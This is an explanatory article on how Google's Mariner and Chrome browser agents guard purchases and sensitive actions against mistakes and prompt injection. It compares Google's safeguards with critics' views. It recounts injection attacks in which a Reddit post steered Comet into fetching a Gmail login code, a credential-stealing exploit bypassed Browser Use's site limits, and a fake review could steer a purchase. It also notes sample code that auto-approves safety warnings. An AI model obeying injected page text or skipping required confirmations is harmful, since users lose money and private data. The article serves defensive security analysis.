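A browser agent that completes almost every benchmark task can still be unsafe to use with a credit card unsupervised. It may make a mistake, such as ordering the wrong quantity, or someone may manipulate it through prompt injection. Google trained its models to resist such attacks, but also relied on the agent asking the user before doing anything serious.

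### How the rules on purchases changed

At Mariner's launch, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu promised that it would ask users to confirm sensitive actions such as purchases, but early press reports described tighter limits. According to People Matters, the agent could not check out, pay or fill in card details, and it avoided accepting cookies or terms of service. Data Phoenix's *Google's Project Mariner is an agent that browses the web* also reported the limits on cookies and terms, but said Mariner could fill in card details if the user confirmed. Google's announcement is consistent with either account, because a promise to confirm purchases doesn't show that testers could already make them.

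The cloud version was less strict about terms of service. According to Google's help page, Mariner could accept them or finalize a payment once the user approved. For passwords and card details, Mariner might stop and ask the user to take over the browser. Google also built in safeguards to make the agent refuse prohibited requests, including some that broke the company's generative AI policy.

Google warned that Mariner might not always ask for confirmation or recognize a prohibited task. It advised users to supervise the agent closely on important tasks and on sites with sensitive data, and to be ready to press "pause" or "cancel". Close supervision was hard when Mariner was running ten tasks at once.

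Google later became more cautious about payments again. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may ask the user to take over to finalize a payment, accept terms or create an account. It asks for confirmation before actions such as sending messages, submitting forms and opening sites with highly sensitive health or financial data. Google also tells users that they are responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases.

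### One purchase, step by step

If a user of the cloud version asked Mariner to buy a particular pair of running shoes, it would find them, select the size and add them to the cart without asking, because the user could easily undo these steps. If the shop required a login, Mariner would pause while the user took over to type the password. If the shop then presented new terms of service, Mariner should ask for approval. The user would take over again to enter a card number, and Mariner would ask for confirmation before placing the order.

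The final confirmation gives the user a chance to notice the wrong size or a second pair, but it appears only if Mariner recognizes that the next click will place an order. If the shop has labeled the button "Continue", the agent might mistake it for a link to another page of the form. The user also has to read the order carefully, which they may be less likely to do after three earlier interruptions.

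Prompt injection could happen much earlier, perhaps through text in a product review that steers the agent towards a more expensive pair. The user would see the price before paying, but might not realize that a stranger had influenced the choice.

### The check on each action

Google offers outside developers a more formal version of these safeguards. Its *Computer use* documentation, as of October 2026, describes a process in which the model proposes an action, such as a click, and a separate safety system can classify it. If the system allows the action, the developer's program carries it out. If the action needs confirmation, the program has to ask the user and report the approval to the model. If the system blocks the action, the program should stop or otherwise handle the interruption.

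The safety system's policies cover payments, sensitive records, messages, new accounts, changes to files, consent banners and legal agreements. Google also suggests that developers instruct the model to fill in everything for a message or purchase and stop just before the last irreversible click. The user can then approve a finished message with a visible recipient, which is easier to judge than a plan to write one.

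These protections depend on the developer's program. Google's sample code includes a placeholder that displays the safety warning and then approves the action automatically. Developers are meant to replace it with code that asks the user. According to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, Google DeepMind prohibits developers from bypassing required confirmations, but this is a contractual rule that a careless developer could still break.

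Developers can switch off some of the policies for legitimate reasons. For instance, an agent that archives old log files would be tiresome to use if it asked for confirmation on every file. Google also offers a scan that checks each screenshot for malicious instructions and blocks the agent if it finds any, but the scan is off by default.

### Google's case for several layers

Google's defense against prompt injection starts with training, announced at Mariner's launch, that was meant to make the model put the user's instructions above third-party text. On 20 May 2025, the day Mariner opened to subscribers, Google DeepMind (2025) described part of this work, an automated system that constantly attacked Gemini in realistic ways to find its weaknesses. Google DeepMind said that this and other measures had significantly increased Gemini's protection rate against injected instructions during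 tool use.

Google adds other checks because it expects training to fail sometimes. If a web page fools the model, the safety system may still flag the resulting payment, and if it doesn't, the user may notice. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that indirect prompt injection was not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Google claims that these layers make attacks difficult and costly, but doesn't promise to stop them all.

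If a model, a safety system and a user each missed one attack in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. In practice, their mistakes are likely to be related, because an attack that makes a harmful action look routine can fool both the model and the safety system, so neither asks the user to confirm it.

### Why critics think training is not enough

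Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *Agentic Browser Security* (2025) that the weakness arises because a language model receives the user's instructions and the contents of a web page in a single stream of text. Nobody has found a convincing way to make models reliably distinguish the two. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions on the page, but can't guarantee that it won't.

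Google's own researchers accept much of this. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, quotes a Google paper by Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive, who acknowledge that current models do not rigorously separate instructions from untrusted material. Mariner worked in a planning loop, which they say puts an agent at greater risk because malicious data has a new chance to hijack it in every cycle.

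The "lethal trifecta" in Willison's title combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into handing over the data. Mariner's grocery demonstration involved little private data. The furniture task that Google advertised was more dangerous because it began in the user's inbox, where anyone can send a message, and ended on Taskrabbit, where the agent could type what it had read into a form.

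Confirmation steps do not fully solve the problem of prompt injection, because they cover only actions that the system recognizes as sensitive. A payment is fairly easy to recognize, but an agent can also leak information by opening a web address that contains it, and this looks like ordinary browsing.

Willison was also uneasy about Google's approach to testing for injections. In security, he wrote, a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because attackers look for the few that work. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. "Worthless" is too strong for a single user, who may never visit a malicious page, but it is more reasonable for a browser feature with millions of users, since an attacker can put the same text in front of many agents.

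Willison prefers the stricter rule in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by researchers from organizations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Microsoft and Google. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, its designers must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. For example, an agent asked to email a user's schedule to their boss can lock in the recipient before it opens the calendar. A malicious calendar entry might then corrupt the message, but it could not change who receives it.

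Mariner would be hard to build that way. It had to look at each page before deciding where to click, so untrusted content influenced nearly everything it did. The researchers accept that their designs prevent agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks, but Google wanted a browser agent that could do so.

### Attacks on other browser agents

Several tests in 2025 showed that these attacks were practical. Researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that malicious text in a Reddit post could make the agent in Perplexity's Comet look up the user's email address and fetch a login code from their Gmail account. Perplexity tried to fix the problem, but Willison notes that the fixes were later defeated.

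Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, examined the code of Browser Use, the open-source agent with the 89% WebVoyager score. They built a working attack that stole login details. They also found a way to bypass the agent's limits on which websites it could visit. The software around the model can therefore create weaknesses that training the model would not fix.

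Anthropic published failure rates for its Chrome extension. In 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time when the agent worked without human intervention, and 11.2% of the time after Anthropic added protections. Willison, in *8 posts tagged “browser-agents”*, called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the risks. Anthropic did not recommend using the agent without human intervention, and by default the extension asked before taking high-risk actions.

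In December 2025, Willison, a leading critic of browser agents, used the same extension to find a forgotten setting in his Cloudflare account. It took less than two minutes. He called the experience very positive but said he had watched the agent "like a hawk".

These findings make it likely that Mariner was also vulnerable, because it read untrusted pages with a language model. They don't show how vulnerable it was, because the agents used different models and safeguards. Results from 2025 are also a poor guide to how often attacks succeed against current agents.

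### What outsiders knew about Mariner

Comments on Mariner itself were mostly warnings. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, wrote a week after the launch that Google would be responsible for Mariner's infrastructure, but businesses would have to control access to their own data and set up their own guardrails. Zenity had a commercial interest in that conclusion and did not report any tests. Its advice also made little sense for the version Google later sold, which was restricted to personal accounts, so individuals had to supervise the agent themselves.

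BGR's *Google’s new Gemini AI agents look amazing, but Project Mariner worries me* (2024) complained that Google had explained how it planned to deal with prompt injection but not what it would do with people's browsing data. The help page later covered part of this. By default, Google trained its generative models on conversations with Mariner but not on screen captures or other page content, and users could change both settings.

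Willison, Zenity, BGR, and Mudryi and colleagues describe no successful attack on Mariner. In June 2025, Willison listed products in which researchers had found ways to steal data. The list included Google's Bard, NotebookLM and AI Studio, and OpenAI's Operator, but not Mariner. The absence of reported attacks is weak evidence that Mariner was secure. At the time of Willison's list, it had been on sale for less than a month, only to Ultra subscribers in the United States. Its code was also closed, and Mudryi and colleagues had specifically looked for an open-source agent to study.

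Google may well have measured how often prompt injection succeeds against Mariner, but it hasn't published a failure rate that its supporters or critics could cite. The AI Agent Index found no safety evaluation or outside red-teaming of the first version. The October 2025 model card for the model behind the later version describes internal red-teaming and safety reviews but doesn't give a success rate for injected instructions.

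### A cloud browser or the user's own

Moving Mariner to virtual machines limited the harm an attack could do. The agent didn't have the user's logins there, so a malicious recipe page couldn't send it into their bank account. An agent in the user's own browser may already have access to their email, shops and bank, so Parker (2025) warned in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the impact of an attack could be severe.

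The cloud browser loses much of this advantage when the user signs in. Take over is meant to keep the password away from the agent, but the agent then works inside the signed-in account. If the task is to read an inbox, a malicious email is equally dangerous in either browser.

Gemini Agent also uses a cloud browser, but it keeps users signed in to some accounts for longer. It saves cookies containing sign-in details for future sessions, according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, although users can delete them. Google advises against scheduling sensitive tasks because a user who is offline may be unable to stop a mistake. Users can also approve all of the agent's planned tasks at once with a "Confirm all" button, which is convenient but weakens confirmation as a safeguard.

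Gemini Spark can use either kind of browser, according to Google's help page on auto browse. The risk therefore depends on which browser Spark uses and which accounts are open in it.

### Chrome's answer

In December 2025, shortly before auto browse launched, Parker set out a security design that went well beyond what Google had described for Mariner. He called the model that plans the agent's actions "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection because it reads untrusted pages. Google still trained the model on known attacks and told it to favor the user's instructions, but it also added protections outside the model in case it is fooled.

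One of these is a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can reject it. This model receives only a description of the action, not the unfiltered page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Parker wrote that the design was partly inspired by a two-model arrangement in which one model is shielded from untrusted content. Willison had proposed that arrangement in 2023, so Google had adopted part of its critics' advice.

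Another protection limits which websites the agent can use. For a shopping task, the agent might be allowed to read a recipe site but to click and type only on the supermarket's site. Even if the recipe page took control of the agent, Chrome should stop it from opening the user's email. Parker acknowledged that the first version was simpler than the full design and did not yet keep a separate list of read-only sites.

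Chrome also asks for confirmation before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites. It checks a fixed list, so the safeguard doesn't depend on a model detecting the danger. Confirmation is less certain before a purchase or message, when the agent, in Parker's words, "will try to pause". A separate classifier scans every page for injected instructions while the agent works.

This answers the objections much better than training alone, especially on the theft of data from unrelated accounts. It protects less against attacks that stay within the user's task. If a fake review leads the agent to choose one pair of shoes over another, the critic may not block the choice, because the website is allowed and the action matches the user's request.

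### Attacks in the wild and later tests

In April 2026, Google published a study of how often people were planting such instructions on public web pages. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that stores two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. They looked for typical phrases, had Gemini classify the matches and checked the results by hand. Many of the instructions they found were pranks or attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business. A small number were meant to steal data, and these were unsophisticated.

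That supports Google's view that the immediate danger to most users was modest. But malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. The study probably also missed some of the best attacks, because it searched for known wording in an archive that excludes most social media. Brave's attack on Comet, for example, had used a Reddit post.

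In June, Quiros (2026) announced more defenses for developers in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*. Google said it had trained the model specifically against prompt injection. Businesses could also require confirmation for sensitive actions and have a task stop automatically when the system detected an attack. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted that both safeguards were optional and that Google had published no research or red-team results to support its training claims.

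In November 2026, Webrazzi's *Google'dan yapay zeka ajanları için simüle edilmiş internet ortamı* reported on Mirror Dimension, a simulated internet in which Google can test Chrome's agents against prompt injection without touching real websites. Such a test can show whether an agent would complete a fraudulent payment, without putting anyone's money at risk. Chrome's security team was already attacking its agent with artificial malicious sites in December 2025 and using the success rate of those attacks to judge each change to its defenses. Parker did not disclose the rate.
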